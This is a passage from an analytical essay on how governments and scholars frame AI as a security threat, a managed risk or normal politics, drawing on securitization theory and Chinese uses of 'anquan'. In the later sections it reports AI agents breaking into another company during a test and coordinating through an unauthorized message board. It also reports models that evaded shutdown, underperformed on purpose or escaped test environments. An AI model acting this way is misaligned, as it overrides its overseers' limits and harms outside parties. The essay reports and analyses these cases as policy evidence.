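Misuse and loss of control threaten each state as well as humanity, so a government that focuses on them can protect others while protecting itself. In Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's account, the linkage turns negative when a government cares most about beating its rival to the technology. It then has reasons to militarize AI, spend more on the race and take fewer precautions, and its rival has less reason to trust any agreement it offers. By this standard, the USCC's 2024 proposal is an example of negative linkage, because the commissioners asked for speed and priority access to equipment and set no safety conditions in the recommendation. Aschenbrenner's project would combine positive and negative linkage, because the government would guard the model weights but would also race, at least until it had a comfortable lead.

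The worst outcome is war. If one country seems close to an AI system that would give it a permanent advantage, its rivals may decide to bomb its data centers while they still can. Futerman thinks the danger is greatest between nuclear powers, because a state that expects to lose its deterrent has little reason to wait. He adds that the same danger could push the two powers toward an agreement, since neither can be sure of winning and both could prefer the existing balance. Aschenbrenner also expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike, at least initially. He thinks a commanding American lead would stabilize the situation, but the United States would have to build that lead during the period when its rivals have the most reason to attack.

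## The case for managing AI as a risk

Advocates of humanity securitization and of national securitization agree that AI threatens survival, but disagree about whether the survival at stake is humanity's or a nation's. A third group would rather drop the language of survival and favors riskification, in which governments would take lasting precautions with AI, somewhat as they do with aircraft or nuclear power stations.

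Olaf Corry (2012) developed the concept of riskification for climate policy in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, eleven years before he and Hobson criticized existential security. At the time, some scholars argued that risk had become the new security. *National security risks?*, an article on Britain's security strategy, summarizes their view that governments were moving from defense and urgency to preparedness and prevention. They thought risk language widened securitization, because exceptional measures became permanent and applied to hypothetical dangers. Corry answered that risk politics is separate from securitization and has its own advantages and dangers.

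Corry distinguishes a threat, which directly causes harm, from a risk, which lies in the conditions that make harm possible. In a building, an arsonist is a threat, while dry timber and blocked exits create a risk. Arresting the arsonist ends the threat, but the owner has to keep the exits clear for as long as anyone uses the building. *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance* (Morsut and Engen, 2023) quotes Corry's definition of riskification as a plan "to govern the conditions of possibility for harm". Most of the effort in riskification goes into making the referent object less vulnerable, whereas securitization directs effort against something outside it.

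Morsut and Engen add that a threat has a clear source and time frame, while a risk may come from many sources at an uncertain time. By this standard, loss of control over AI is mostly a risk for now, because nobody can say which system would escape or when. By contrast, a known terrorist group with a stolen model would be a threat.

### One pathogen, three policies

In 2024, Mark Rhinard and colleagues added normal politics to this distinction to create a three-part scheme for comparing climate policies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted the scheme for AI.

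| | Threat | Risk | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speakers describe | Direct harm to something whose survival is at stake | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something people can measure, adapt and change |
| What they call for | Defense against an outside danger | Better governance and more resilience | The most useful balance with other goods |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Precaution, including safety margins | Trade-offs |

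Suppose an AI model could help someone with little training make a dangerous pathogen. Officials who treat this as a threat look for whoever would make it, perhaps a terrorist group or a hostile state's laboratory. They might watch the suspects in secret and order the developer to switch the model off overnight, without a hearing. The emergency ends when they catch the group or destroy the laboratory.

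Officials who treat an AI-assisted biological attack as a risk can act without identifying a suspect. They ask what information the model will give users, who can buy synthetic DNA and how soon hospitals would notice an outbreak. They would probably make developers test every new model and build in a safety margin by applying stricter safeguards as soon as the tests can no longer rule out serious help to an attacker. They would also pay for disease monitoring and vaccine production. These measures have no end date, because the conditions that make an attack possible remain even if nobody ever attempts one.

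In normal politics, a parliament would weigh the danger against the benefits to medical research, since a model that can help a terrorist understand viruses can also help a vaccine developer. It might require a modest filter and leave the rest to the courts, or accept some danger, as societies do with cars.

Some measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, fit all three approaches, but a government would carry them out differently under each. A government that treated AI as a threat might give suppliers a secret list of suspect customers, while one that managed it as a risk would have suppliers check every order indefinitely. In normal politics, the government could drop the checks if they cost laboratories too much.

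### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells used the scheme to study how influential Americans talk about AI. They chose twenty-five texts, which they call speech acts, from government bodies, technical and scientific groups and the press. They used text-analysis software to label passages with thirty codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation". They took the first codes from securitization theory and added more after an initial reading. Then they counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together.

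The researchers mainly compare two official documents, the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings in the report and 1.60% in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% in the report and 20.32% in the order. They classify the report as threat-based and also counted 696 references to China in it.

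They classify the executive order as risk-based. "Risk" alone accounted for 42.24% of its codings, and the order mostly concerns prevention. They don't place it in normal politics, because it singles AI out from other risks and names national security as something AI could harm. They place only two texts in that category. One is a September 2024 speech by Secretary of State Antony Blinken on AI and sustainable development, in which he named no enemy and nothing in need of protection.

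The counts for the whole collection suggest that discussion of catastrophe was mostly separate from discussion of military competition, a division that the labels "threat" and "risk" partly hide. Passages coded "regulation" overlapped with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times, a big difference even though "risk" was about three times as common overall. "Militarization" overlapped with "risk" 27 times and with "threat" 11 times, which is close to what their overall frequencies would predict, so military passages were not especially likely to be coded "threat". They were more likely to be coded "adversary", which overlapped with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. "Catastrophic" never overlapped with "militarization".

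In most of the scientific and technical texts, the referent object was humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the first three IDAIS statements as risk-based because the scientists wanted AI on governments' regular agendas and, in the researchers' reading, did not ask for extraordinary measures. That classification fits the scientists' requests for registration and audits better than their request that governments require the immediate termination of dangerous systems. The researchers class the one-sentence statement on extinction of May 2023 as threat-based, although its signatories wrote of "the risk of extinction", because the signatories compared AI to nuclear war and called for urgent priority. The researchers therefore judged whole arguments as well as counting words, and another reader could judge some of them differently.

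### What the numbers can support

The researchers offer two explanations for the contrast between the official texts. One is that an institution's mandate shapes its language, so a security commission talks about adversaries, while a White House responsible for many departments talks about regulation. The other is the president's politics, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Joe Biden's presidency. They call the second explanation inconclusive and note that Trump's 2020 order on the government's own use of AI mostly avoided threat language.

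The study can't separate the two. The NSCAI's report and the executive order had different mandates and came out four years apart, under different presidents. In those years ChatGPT appeared and hundreds of experts warned that AI could cause human extinction. Any of these differences could account for the numbers. The sample is also small, at twenty-five texts, and the researchers picked them by hand rather than at random. They included texts with conflicting views, which guards against one-sided selection but doesn't make the sample representative. They also don't report whether a second person coding the same passages would have reached similar totals.

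A code's share also depends partly on the document's topic. The highest figure they report for "militarization", 43.7%, comes from *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2020 briefing by the Congressional Research Service. They take this as a sign of a stronger focus on immediate threats. But the service writes nonpartisan background reports for members of Congress, and one about military AI will mention military uses often, whether or not its author wants AI treated as an emergency.

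The study is good evidence that American officials had both vocabularies available, but weak evidence about why they chose one or the other. It covers securitizing moves but contains little about whether any audience accepted them.

### Thresholds

Much of the current regulation of advanced AI relies on thresholds, which fit Corry's account well. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. The developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Nobody has to show that the model has harmed anyone or that an enemy wants it. Computation only roughly indicates what a model can do, and lawmakers used it as a safety margin.

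The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence by an international group of experts, takes a similar approach. It sorts the dangers into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and leaves the choice of policy to governments. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, also helped convene the IDAIS scientists. The same person can therefore use risk language when assessing evidence for governments and something closer to threat language when urging them to act.

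AI companies set their own thresholds, based on what a model can do. The highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is "Critical", and the April 2025 version required the company to halt further development of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. This rule is harder to classify than the European one. It resembles an emergency measure because it stops work that would otherwise continue and suspends the usual weighing of costs and benefits. But it also resembles a precaution, because the company wrote it in advance, published it and tied it to a test result.

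Nuclear reactor operators work under comparable rules. A reactor shuts down when certain readings pass a limit, and nobody regards this as a suspension of normal politics, because regulators approved the limit beforehand. In the three-part scheme, threat language justifies secrecy and unconstrained action. A halt with a public trigger, a defined scope and a known way to end it involves neither, so it is better described as precaution, even if it is drastic for the developer. A company that stops its own work also breaks no political rule.

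If a government could stop every developer, a halt could still be a precaution, provided that a law defined the trigger and let developers appeal. It would be an emergency power, even with a numerical threshold, if officials could decide for themselves, on secret evidence, that the threshold had been crossed and keep the halt in place for as long as they liked. Much also depends on who measures the risk. Morsut and Engen point out that people who assess risks bring their own assumptions and beliefs to the task, and a developer that tests its own model also has money at stake.

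So far, company thresholds have done more to set the terms of a model's release than to prevent it. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company had paused some of its work in August, and two days after the announcement it began releasing the model to selected customers, with its most powerful cyber capabilities restricted.

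Anthropic has weakened its own version of the emergency brake, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped the pledge that month and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies on regular risk reports and published safety plans. This is closer to pure riskification because it replaces a fixed stopping point with continuous management. It also makes pausing depend on competition, so Anthropic would not pause in a close race, where Aschenbrenner expects developers to skip their checks.

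### Why risk language might last

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that governments can keep up cooperation more easily if they talk about AI as a risk. They can acknowledge a serious danger without naming one another as its source, and they don't need to sustain a sense of crisis, which is hard to do for decades. Regulators also already have procedures for testing and reporting, which they can extend to AI. The researchers hope AI could eventually move from risk management into normal politics.

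A shared test for dangerous biological capabilities shows the appeal of managing AI as a risk. Two rival governments could each use it for their own reasons, without agreeing on who is to blame for the danger. They could later compare results, which would take less trust than the kind of treaty Aschenbrenner rejects.

The twenty-five texts don't test this argument, because the researchers studied what Americans said and not how foreign governments responded. The researchers also acknowledge that their approach needs trust between states, transparent and standardized risk management, and rules that keep pace with the technology. Rival states have little trust in each other, and a change of language alone is unlikely to create it.

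### Precaution without end

Risk management can also make people permanently insecure. Aradau and Van Munster (2007), in *Governing terrorism through risk*, studied how governments handled terrorism after the September 2001 attacks. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite this work when they warn that risk language can make insecurity seem normal and encourage people to police themselves. An emergency can end, but officials managing risks can always find more conditions that might lead to harm.

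Other fields show where managing AI as a risk can lead. In *Riskification and the production of threat*, Aanonsen and Knudsen compare an American system for detecting intrusions into government networks with parts of Prevent, the British counter-terrorism program. They describe calculating and profiling risk as the default way of governing security in such fields. For AI, the equivalent would be companies checking every user's identity and scanning conversations for signs of dangerous intent, with no end date.

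Corry would answer that lasting precaution is different from permanent emergency. A legislature can publish a precautionary rule, courts can review it, and voters can have it repealed. Regulators can also test models instead of watching the public, although this works less well for models that anyone can download, as is also true of the IDAIS scientists' proposals. A legislature could limit the pressure to watch users by deciding in advance how much danger it will accept. Without that threshold, almost any amount of monitoring can be defended as a reasonable safety margin.

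### Could it justify a halt?

People who fear extinction from AI worry instead that risk management is too mild. Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024) give them some support in *Variations of riskification*, a study of how four cities in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands were adapting to climate change. They found that officials treated it as a technical matter for experts, with little urgency and no extraordinary measures. In Halmstad, Sweden, politicians were barely involved, and civil servants relied heavily on outside consultants. The researchers warn that this approach can make the public complacent and push aside more ambitious plans. They suggest that future studies examine whether treating the problem as existential would bring more attention and money.

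Risk management could similarly reduce the political question of whether anyone should build an AI system smarter than people to whether the latest model passed its tests. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concede part of this point. They think securitization would probably have to come before a public authority could register, monitor and control every model above a certain capability, though not before a simple duty to report. A general halt would be a stronger measure than either.

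Defenders of riskification can cite Morsut and Engen, who treat pandemic lockdowns and compulsory masks as precautionary measures because the authorities explained them openly and the public largely saw them as legitimate. If a government can close most of a country's businesses as a precaution, it can presumably stop a few companies from training larger models. Floyd, however, treats the pandemic response as a clear case of securitization. A concept of riskification broad enough to cover lockdowns can also support a halt to training larger models, but it no longer differs much from securitization.

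Timing is the greater difficulty. Governments imposed lockdowns when people were already dying, whereas advocates of halting AI development want to act before a disaster. OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 show that a developer will sometimes stop part of its work without anyone declaring an emergency, but they lasted only weeks and came after the company's agents had attacked another firm. A halt lasting years, across rival countries and before any great harm, would require governments to give up visible benefits because of a danger they cannot yet measure.

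## The case for keeping AI out of security politics

People who want to manage AI as a risk still single it out for special precautions. Others think governments should handle it mainly through normal politics, but their reasons differ. Wæver distrusts security language in general. Some critics of the AI industry object only to talk of extinction, which they think distracts from harms people already suffer and helps large companies. Another argument is that treating AI as a security issue, with the United States and Britain in the lead, keeps other countries from developing AI themselves. The French government took up this argument before it hosted the Paris summit.

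Keeping AI out of security politics is different from asking governments to leave it alone. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011), a study of how scholars use the concept, distinguishes moving an issue into public debate from dropping it from politics altogether, and suggests keeping the word "desecuritization" for the first. A government that hands AI to a technical committee and stops discussing it would also shut down debate.

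### Security as a failure of politics

The 1998 book by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde describes security as "a failure to deal with issues of normal politics". Taureck (2006), in *Securitization theory and securitization studies*, quotes this line but treats it as Wæver's own preference. In her view, the theory explains what security does but offers no basis for judging whether that is good, so the preference needs separate reasons.

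Wæver gives several reasons for keeping issues out of security politics in his 1995 essay, most of them while discussing environmental security. One is that once people see an issue as a test of survival, it takes priority over everything else. He compares this to war as Clausewitz described it: the decision to fight is political, but each side then has to commit all its forces. A government that calls AI a matter of survival will find it hard to weigh AI against privacy or jobs.

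Treating an issue as a security matter also concentrates power. Wæver likens opposing a ruling elite on such an issue to playing against an opponent who can change the rules at any time. The rulers can keep information secret as well, and *Reconstructing desecuritisation* points out that the public may then never learn the facts that would make it demand a return to normal politics. If a government classified every serious accident at an AI laboratory, voters could not judge whether its emergency powers were still necessary.

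Wæver borrows two further warnings from writers on the environment. Richard Moss thought security language would encourage centralized, even military, responses to problems that central agencies handle badly. Daniel Deudney thought it would encourage people to divide the world into "us" and "them". Wæver adds that a country looking for threats abroad tends to overlook its own contribution to the problem. The last point fits AI well, because American officials who regard Chinese AI as the danger have less reason to look closely at American laboratories, which build many of the most powerful systems.

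Finally, security protects what already exists, whether or not it deserves protection, and in AI that includes the dominance of a few companies.

Wæver cites Buzan's preference for making producers and consumers bear the costs of the environmental damage they do, instead of giving the state emergency powers modeled on war. The equivalent for AI would be a liability law that makes developers pay for the harm their systems cause. Courts could apply such a law even if no one agreed on whether AI threatens humanity.

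Wæver allows exceptions, and *Reconstructing desecuritisation* quotes him as saying that some prospects are so worrying that responsible people will choose "securitisation in order to block the worst". His example is the European Union, whose supporters warned that Europe could return to its violent past. Because the threat was a shared history rather than a neighboring country, the warning helped prevent many smaller conflicts in which neighbors would have treated each other as threats. He criticizes theorists who want to open up every question and recommend "living dangerously".

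The IDAIS scientists also warn of a danger common to rival states, so they could claim the same exception. Wæver might not agree, since he thinks the decision to securitize should be made case by case, but his preference for less security doesn't rule out their position.

### The companies' motives

Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which follows automated decision-making in Europe, makes the most direct accusation against AI companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. In December 1953, he recounts, American cigarette executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He thinks AI executives have found a better strategy, which is to talk about enormous future dangers so that present ones look small and only the companies seem able to control the technology.

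Kayser-Bril's evidence is circumstantial. Elon Musk and other executives signed the March 2023 letter calling for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. European lawmakers were then negotiating the AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. He also says Musk used a similar trick in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to derail plans for high-speed rail in California.

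This shows that the companies had something to gain, but not that they were insincere. An executive who fears AI may want every company to pause and still refuse to pause alone, because competitors would carry on. Many signatories of the 2023 warnings were academics with no AI company to protect. Kayser-Bril qualifies his claims about motives with "perhaps" and "more likely", and cites no internal document in which a company describes such a plan.

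### Whether the talk distracts

Even sincere warnings can distract people, so the claim that they do needs separate evidence. Kayser-Bril relies on a sequence of events. A US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 discussed AI's risks without mentioning societal collapse. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

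The sequence is suggestive, but the French government's behavior doesn't fit it. *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) reports that France almost sank the AI Act by trying to weaken its restrictions on powerful systems, while playing down the grave risks that companies supposedly benefited from discussing. A government could therefore want weaker rules even without talk of extinction.

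*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) describes another awkward case. The Center for AI Safety, which had organized the one-sentence statement, helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable. The governor vetoed it. Critics complained that bills like this one steered the debate toward speculative threats. They may be right, but a group trying to protect AI companies would be unlikely to ask for them to be made liable.

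Bareis and colleagues make a more plausible general argument that politicians and the public have limited attention, so time spent on one possible future can't be spent on something else. Their examples show that existential risk reached policymakers, but not that other work stopped as a result. One example is also doubtful. They credit Vice President JD Vance's circle with helping to move existential risk to the center of American policy, although Vance had told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be won by "handwringing about safety".

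Some experimental evidence counts against the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe distract the general public from immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi showed people news headlines about AI and then asked about their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe, but not less about immediate harms. The experiments don't show whether the same is true in a parliament, where time is scarcer and lobbyists are present.

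### Hidden assumptions

Bareis and colleagues' main contribution is a review of what the academic literature on existential risk from AI takes for granted. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of scholarly journals, and found 233 publications. They removed duplicates and unsuitable papers, and at least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81.

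Many papers compare machines with people and take success at games or standardized tests as a sign that AI is overtaking humans in general. A considerable share describe dangerous AI in terms of consciousness or sentience, which nobody knows how to measure. Others put a probability or a date on catastrophe, which the researchers think makes guesses look like measurements and the people who offer them seem like experts on the future. Almost none of the papers discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, data centers and politics.

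Bareis and colleagues therefore conclude that the predicted disasters are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that deserve priority. They take the phrase from another writer and use it for problems that would be nice to have compared with present ones. They want policymakers to ask who owns the systems and what the systems run on before accepting a forecast.

The researchers are right to criticize unsupported probabilities and the omission of constraints, since a shortage of chips or electricity could slow AI down considerably. But a conclusion can be true even when the arguments for it are weak. The review covers journal articles up to September 2024, and the researchers acknowledge that much of the debate takes place in books, blogs and commentaries. They also found few critics in the databases and suppose that most of them publish elsewhere. A serious warning also doesn't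 have to assume that AI is conscious, because a program can break into a computer without being aware of anything.

MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, also dismisses existential risk as a distraction from "real and urgent risks", which he says include biological and chemical weapons, disinformation and cyberattacks. He supports government institutes that test AI models for such dangers, and he welcomed Britain's decision to rename its own the AI Security Institute. His argument is only partly one for desecuritization, because he would drop humanity's survival from the agenda but keep much of national security on it.

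### A frame that shuts others out

Pouget, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote his article to advise France seven months before the Paris summit. He argued that the United States and Britain had securitized AI by focusing international discussion on misuse and loss of control of the most advanced models. Many other countries worried more about missing out on the technology.

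A commission appointed by the French government largely dismissed the gravest risks as hype and suggested that talk of them served to justify barriers against new competitors. It objected to an American order that made providers of computing power report when foreigners used it to train powerful models. The commission saw the order as a way to slow foreign AI, assist economic espionage and strengthen American dominance. Pouget notes that the United States had also imposed reporting duties on its own AI companies.

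Security rules can exclude countries without banning anyone, because a new company outside the United States may not be able to afford the testing and documentation that a large American company can. A government with no major AI developer of its own has little bargaining power, so Pouget expects it to accept such rules in exchange for access, even if the rules keep development in a few countries. He wanted France to offer an alternative based on open innovation. It would address risks that matter to more of the world, such as concentrated control over AI, disruption to jobs and the loss of languages and cultures.

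France had its own interests. Investors had recently valued Mistral, a French AI company, at $2 billion, and Pouget warned that France would have to convince others it was not merely protecting such companies. He also told the French government not to deny the dangers outright, because both public and expert opinion favored caution. The reporting order is weak evidence of exclusion, since reporting foreign customers does not exclude them. Chinese open-weight models have also made access easier since 2024, but American officials have responded to them with further security proposals, which is roughly what the French commission would have predicted.

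### If the danger is real

An obvious objection to keeping AI out of security politics is that ordinary politics may act too late. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. In July 2026, the EU postponed the law's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). If people could permanently lose control of a powerful system within days, a process that takes six or seven years offers little protection.

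Wæver can answer that his exception covers this case, because it allows anyone who sees the worst coming to securitize to block it. But he gives no test for recognizing when the worst is coming, so he faces the same problem of late evidence as Floyd. A better reply is that legislatures can pass shutdown rules of the kind the IDAIS scientists want before anyone needs them. This depends on legislators taking the danger seriously before it arrives, though, which is harder if they have been told that it is science fiction.

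The incidents of 2026 make it difficult to dismiss existential risk from AI for lack of observed evidence. In November 2025, El Louadi claimed in the unreviewed paper *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had observed the conditions that existential-risk arguments require, including "autonomous strategic awareness" and misalignment too persistent to fix. He argued that their long absence should make people more skeptical. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had coordinated through an unauthorized message board.

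By El Louadi's own reasoning, people should now be less skeptical, though how much less is debatable. The attack shows that AI agents can act together without human direction and harm an outside company, so loss of control now belongs among the present harms that Kayser-Bril and MacCarthy want governments to address. But it doesn't show that misalignment is impossible to fix or that extinction is likely. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, which is far from seizing power, and OpenAI was able to contain them.

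The evidence on timing is mixed. The attack began on July 11, but OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20. Emergency powers would have been useless between those dates because nobody knew which system to shut down. Better monitoring and a duty to report incidents, both ordinary regulation, might have helped. But the political response was slow. Axios reported a Senate investigation into the breach only in September, and a faster or more destructive attack would have been over long before then.

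Much of what the public knows about the attack comes from reports that OpenAI and outside researchers published in August. If governments had been treating advanced AI as a military secret, those reports might have been classified, and neither the skeptics nor the people warning of catastrophe could have used them to test their claims.

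## How Chinese officials speak of AI safety and security

Most of the people quoted so far write in English and can choose between "safety" and "security". *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) explains that safety usually means preventing harm in general, while security often implies an attacker. Airlines have safety procedures in case an engine fails, and airports have security checks in case someone brings a bomb. Chinese has one everyday word for both, *anquan* (安全). When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, many Chinese readers would have seen no difference, because both names are usually translated the same way.

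The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". This complicates securitization theory, which Wæver based on the history of the word "security" in contests between states. A Chinese official who talks about *anquan* may be claiming special powers against an enemy, or may only want chatbots to stop inventing facts.

### Translating *anquan*

The term "AI *anquan*" doesn't specify the kind of danger, so translators have to choose "safety", "security" or both. Chinese speakers can be more precise when they need to be, with terms such as *guojia anquan* (national security), *wangluo anquan* (cybersecurity) and *shipin anquan* (food safety). DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019) has "security" in its title, while ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, a translation of a 2025 report by the same think tank, the China Academy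 of Information and Communications Technology, has both words.

Chinese institutions make the same choice when they publish in English. *Anquan* appears twice on the title page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest official guidance. The official English uses "Safety" in the title and "Cybersecurity" in the name of TC260, the national standards committee that wrote the framework. Word order can change too. China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes calls itself the China AI Safety and Development Association in English, but its Chinese name puts development before *anquan* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

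The framework's first section opens with a long sentence that uses *anquan* five times. In it, the committee promises to give equal weight to development and *anquan*, to make AI innovation the first priority, and to take the prevention of AI *anquan* risks as its starting point and goal. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* from 2024 contains nearly the same sentence. According to *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the committee supplied that version's English text. The English text paired development with "security" but called the risks "AI safety risks".

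Replacing "safety" with "security" changes the meaning considerably. "Development and safety" could describe a company deciding how much testing to do before a release, while "development and security" suggests a state that wants to grow richer without becoming vulnerable. Similarly, English readers associate "AI safety risks" with accidents and "AI security risks" with hackers and hostile governments.

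The committee uses *anquan* to mean both safety and security. Its list of AI's "inherent" risks includes invented answers, biased training data and stolen model weights, as well as the export controls that "certain countries" use to cut off supplies of chips and software. Few English speakers would call an American export control an AI safety risk, but *anquan* easily covers it, because being unable to buy chips threatens a country's security.

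### Development and security

Chinese officials discuss AI safety and security within a wider doctrine, the holistic national security concept, which Xi Jinping announced in 2014. The doctrine covers the economy, culture, technology and the environment as well as territory and the armed forces, and officials have since added fields such as data and AI. Political security, which includes the Communist Party's hold on power, is at its core.

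The Copenhagen School holds that calling something a security issue takes it out of normal politics. Under Xi's doctrine, security is a permanent concern of almost every part of government, so using the word doesn't in itself mean there is an emergency. To find securitizing moves in Chinese texts, researchers therefore have to look for a claimed threat to survival and a demand for exceptional powers, rather than count how often officials say *anquan*.

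Officials usually pair security with development and deny that the two conflict. In a January 2025 speech, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared them to the brakes and accelerator of a car. He said a driver who can't rely on the brakes won't dare to speed up on a highway. The comparison treats security as a condition for going faster, whereas the IDAIS scientists hold that some systems should not be built until people know how to control them.

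Chinese officials pair development with *anquan* (safety or security) in both domestic and foreign policy. According to a Chinese industry newsletter, a spokesman for China's planning commission promised in July 2026 to speed up work on a national AI law that would balance the two. China had warned in 2023 against AI becoming a "runaway horse", and in September 2026 its ambassador Fu Cong asked the UN Security Council to "attach equal importance to development and security", in a speech quoted by The Indian Express.

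China's main international statement on AI safety and security is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. It gives development and security equal emphasis and asks governments to keep AI under human control. It also opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold back other countries' AI, and asks governments to respect one another's sovereignty. The Initiative therefore combines a concern that humanity shares with complaints mostly about the United States.

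The AI Safety Governance Framework turns the Initiative into advice for companies and regulators. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024, and it wrote the third under the guidance of China's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains how the versions differ. The first concentrated on flaws within AI systems and on their misuse. The second had more on wider effects, such as those on jobs and ethics. The third has much more on robots and on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Wen adds that the framework isn't binding law, but that regulators can use it as a ruler for measuring companies.

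### Where loss of control appears

Loss of control has become more prominent with each version of the framework. The first version already listed the possibility that AI might gather resources, copy itself and seek power among its ethical risks. In 2025 the committee made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. The researcher Wang Yingchun called this a "major leap", according to China Daily (2025), and said the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

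The committee is more concrete in the 2026 version, describing models that altered a script to avoid being shut down, deliberately did worse on tests, or broke out of a test environment and into outside systems to improve their scores. It names no company, but the last description closely matches the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. The committee also notes in the preface that AI has begun to improve itself, and asks people to be alert to whether its speed and direction will escape human prediction and control.

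The document lists these warnings alongside dozens of others, and deceptive models appear in the same chapter as poor data labeling and chip shortages. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, lists more of the dangers in the document, including content that threatens the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. The document contains both a fear of technology escaping human beings and a fear of it escaping the order of state and society. The commentary too neatly assigns the first fear to Americans and the second to China, although it partly acknowledges the overlap when it says that the framework includes all the catastrophic risks Americans discuss.

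One principle in the 2026 version commits the government to act promptly against risks to people's legal rights, the public interest, national security, and the survival and development of humanity. In securitization theory's terms, the principle has at least two referent objects, the state and humanity. The committee doesn't rank them or explain what to do if they conflict, as they would if slowing AI development were safer for humanity but left China behind the United States.

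It mostly recommends riskification, with companies grading risks, testing models, limiting what agents may do and trying out new products under supervision. A policy issued in May 2026 lists "operational loss of control" among the risks of AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, and requires developers to be able to detect and block improper behavior. China has also started drafting a compulsory national standard for agents.

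Officials are much less willing to talk about extinction. When American AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticized "fearmongering", as CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported. A day later, he called for safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The two statements are compatible if AI is dangerous but governable, as most Chinese policymakers seem to think. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told reporters that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

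That same month, according to Outlook India, two senior officials made quite different arguments about *anquan*. Wang Lihong of the internet regulator described loss of control, warning about advanced models that evade their safeguards and attack real systems. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and wanted stronger AI security in response. His warning is closer to national securitization, with a rival's technology as the threat.

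### Promoting AI in the name of security

The best-known application of securitization theory to Chinese AI policy predates ChatGPT. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) argues that the central government is the securitizing actor and that its audience is domestic: local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. He thinks this audience was receptive because of China's historical anxiety about technological weakness, the regime's concern for its own security, and growing tension with other great powers.

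Although China's government is authoritarian, it tends to set broad goals for AI and leave local officials to work out their own plans, so it needs to win their enthusiasm as well as their obedience. A provincial leader who believes that national security depends on AI has a reason to fund laboratories, and a company can present its commercial plans as patriotic.

In Zeng's account, China's government treats too little AI as the threat and uses security language to get people to build more, much as the American commissioners did when they proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. This differs from the usual examples of securitization, such as terrorism or a pandemic, in which governments use emergency measures to stop something. Zeng also warns that security language may convince people at home but push policy toward techno-nationalism, in which a country turns inward and distrusts foreign technology.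 That could hurt an industry that benefits from foreign ideas and customers.

In *ChatGPT as a security threat*, Zeng (2025) describes security language supporting both the development and the control of AI. He argues that ChatGPT's success made Chinese officials afraid of falling behind the United States, which was a reason to build Chinese chatbots quickly. He says it also made them afraid for the country's ideology and the regime, which was a reason to control what those chatbots say. The government did regulate generative AI, partly to preserve stability at home.

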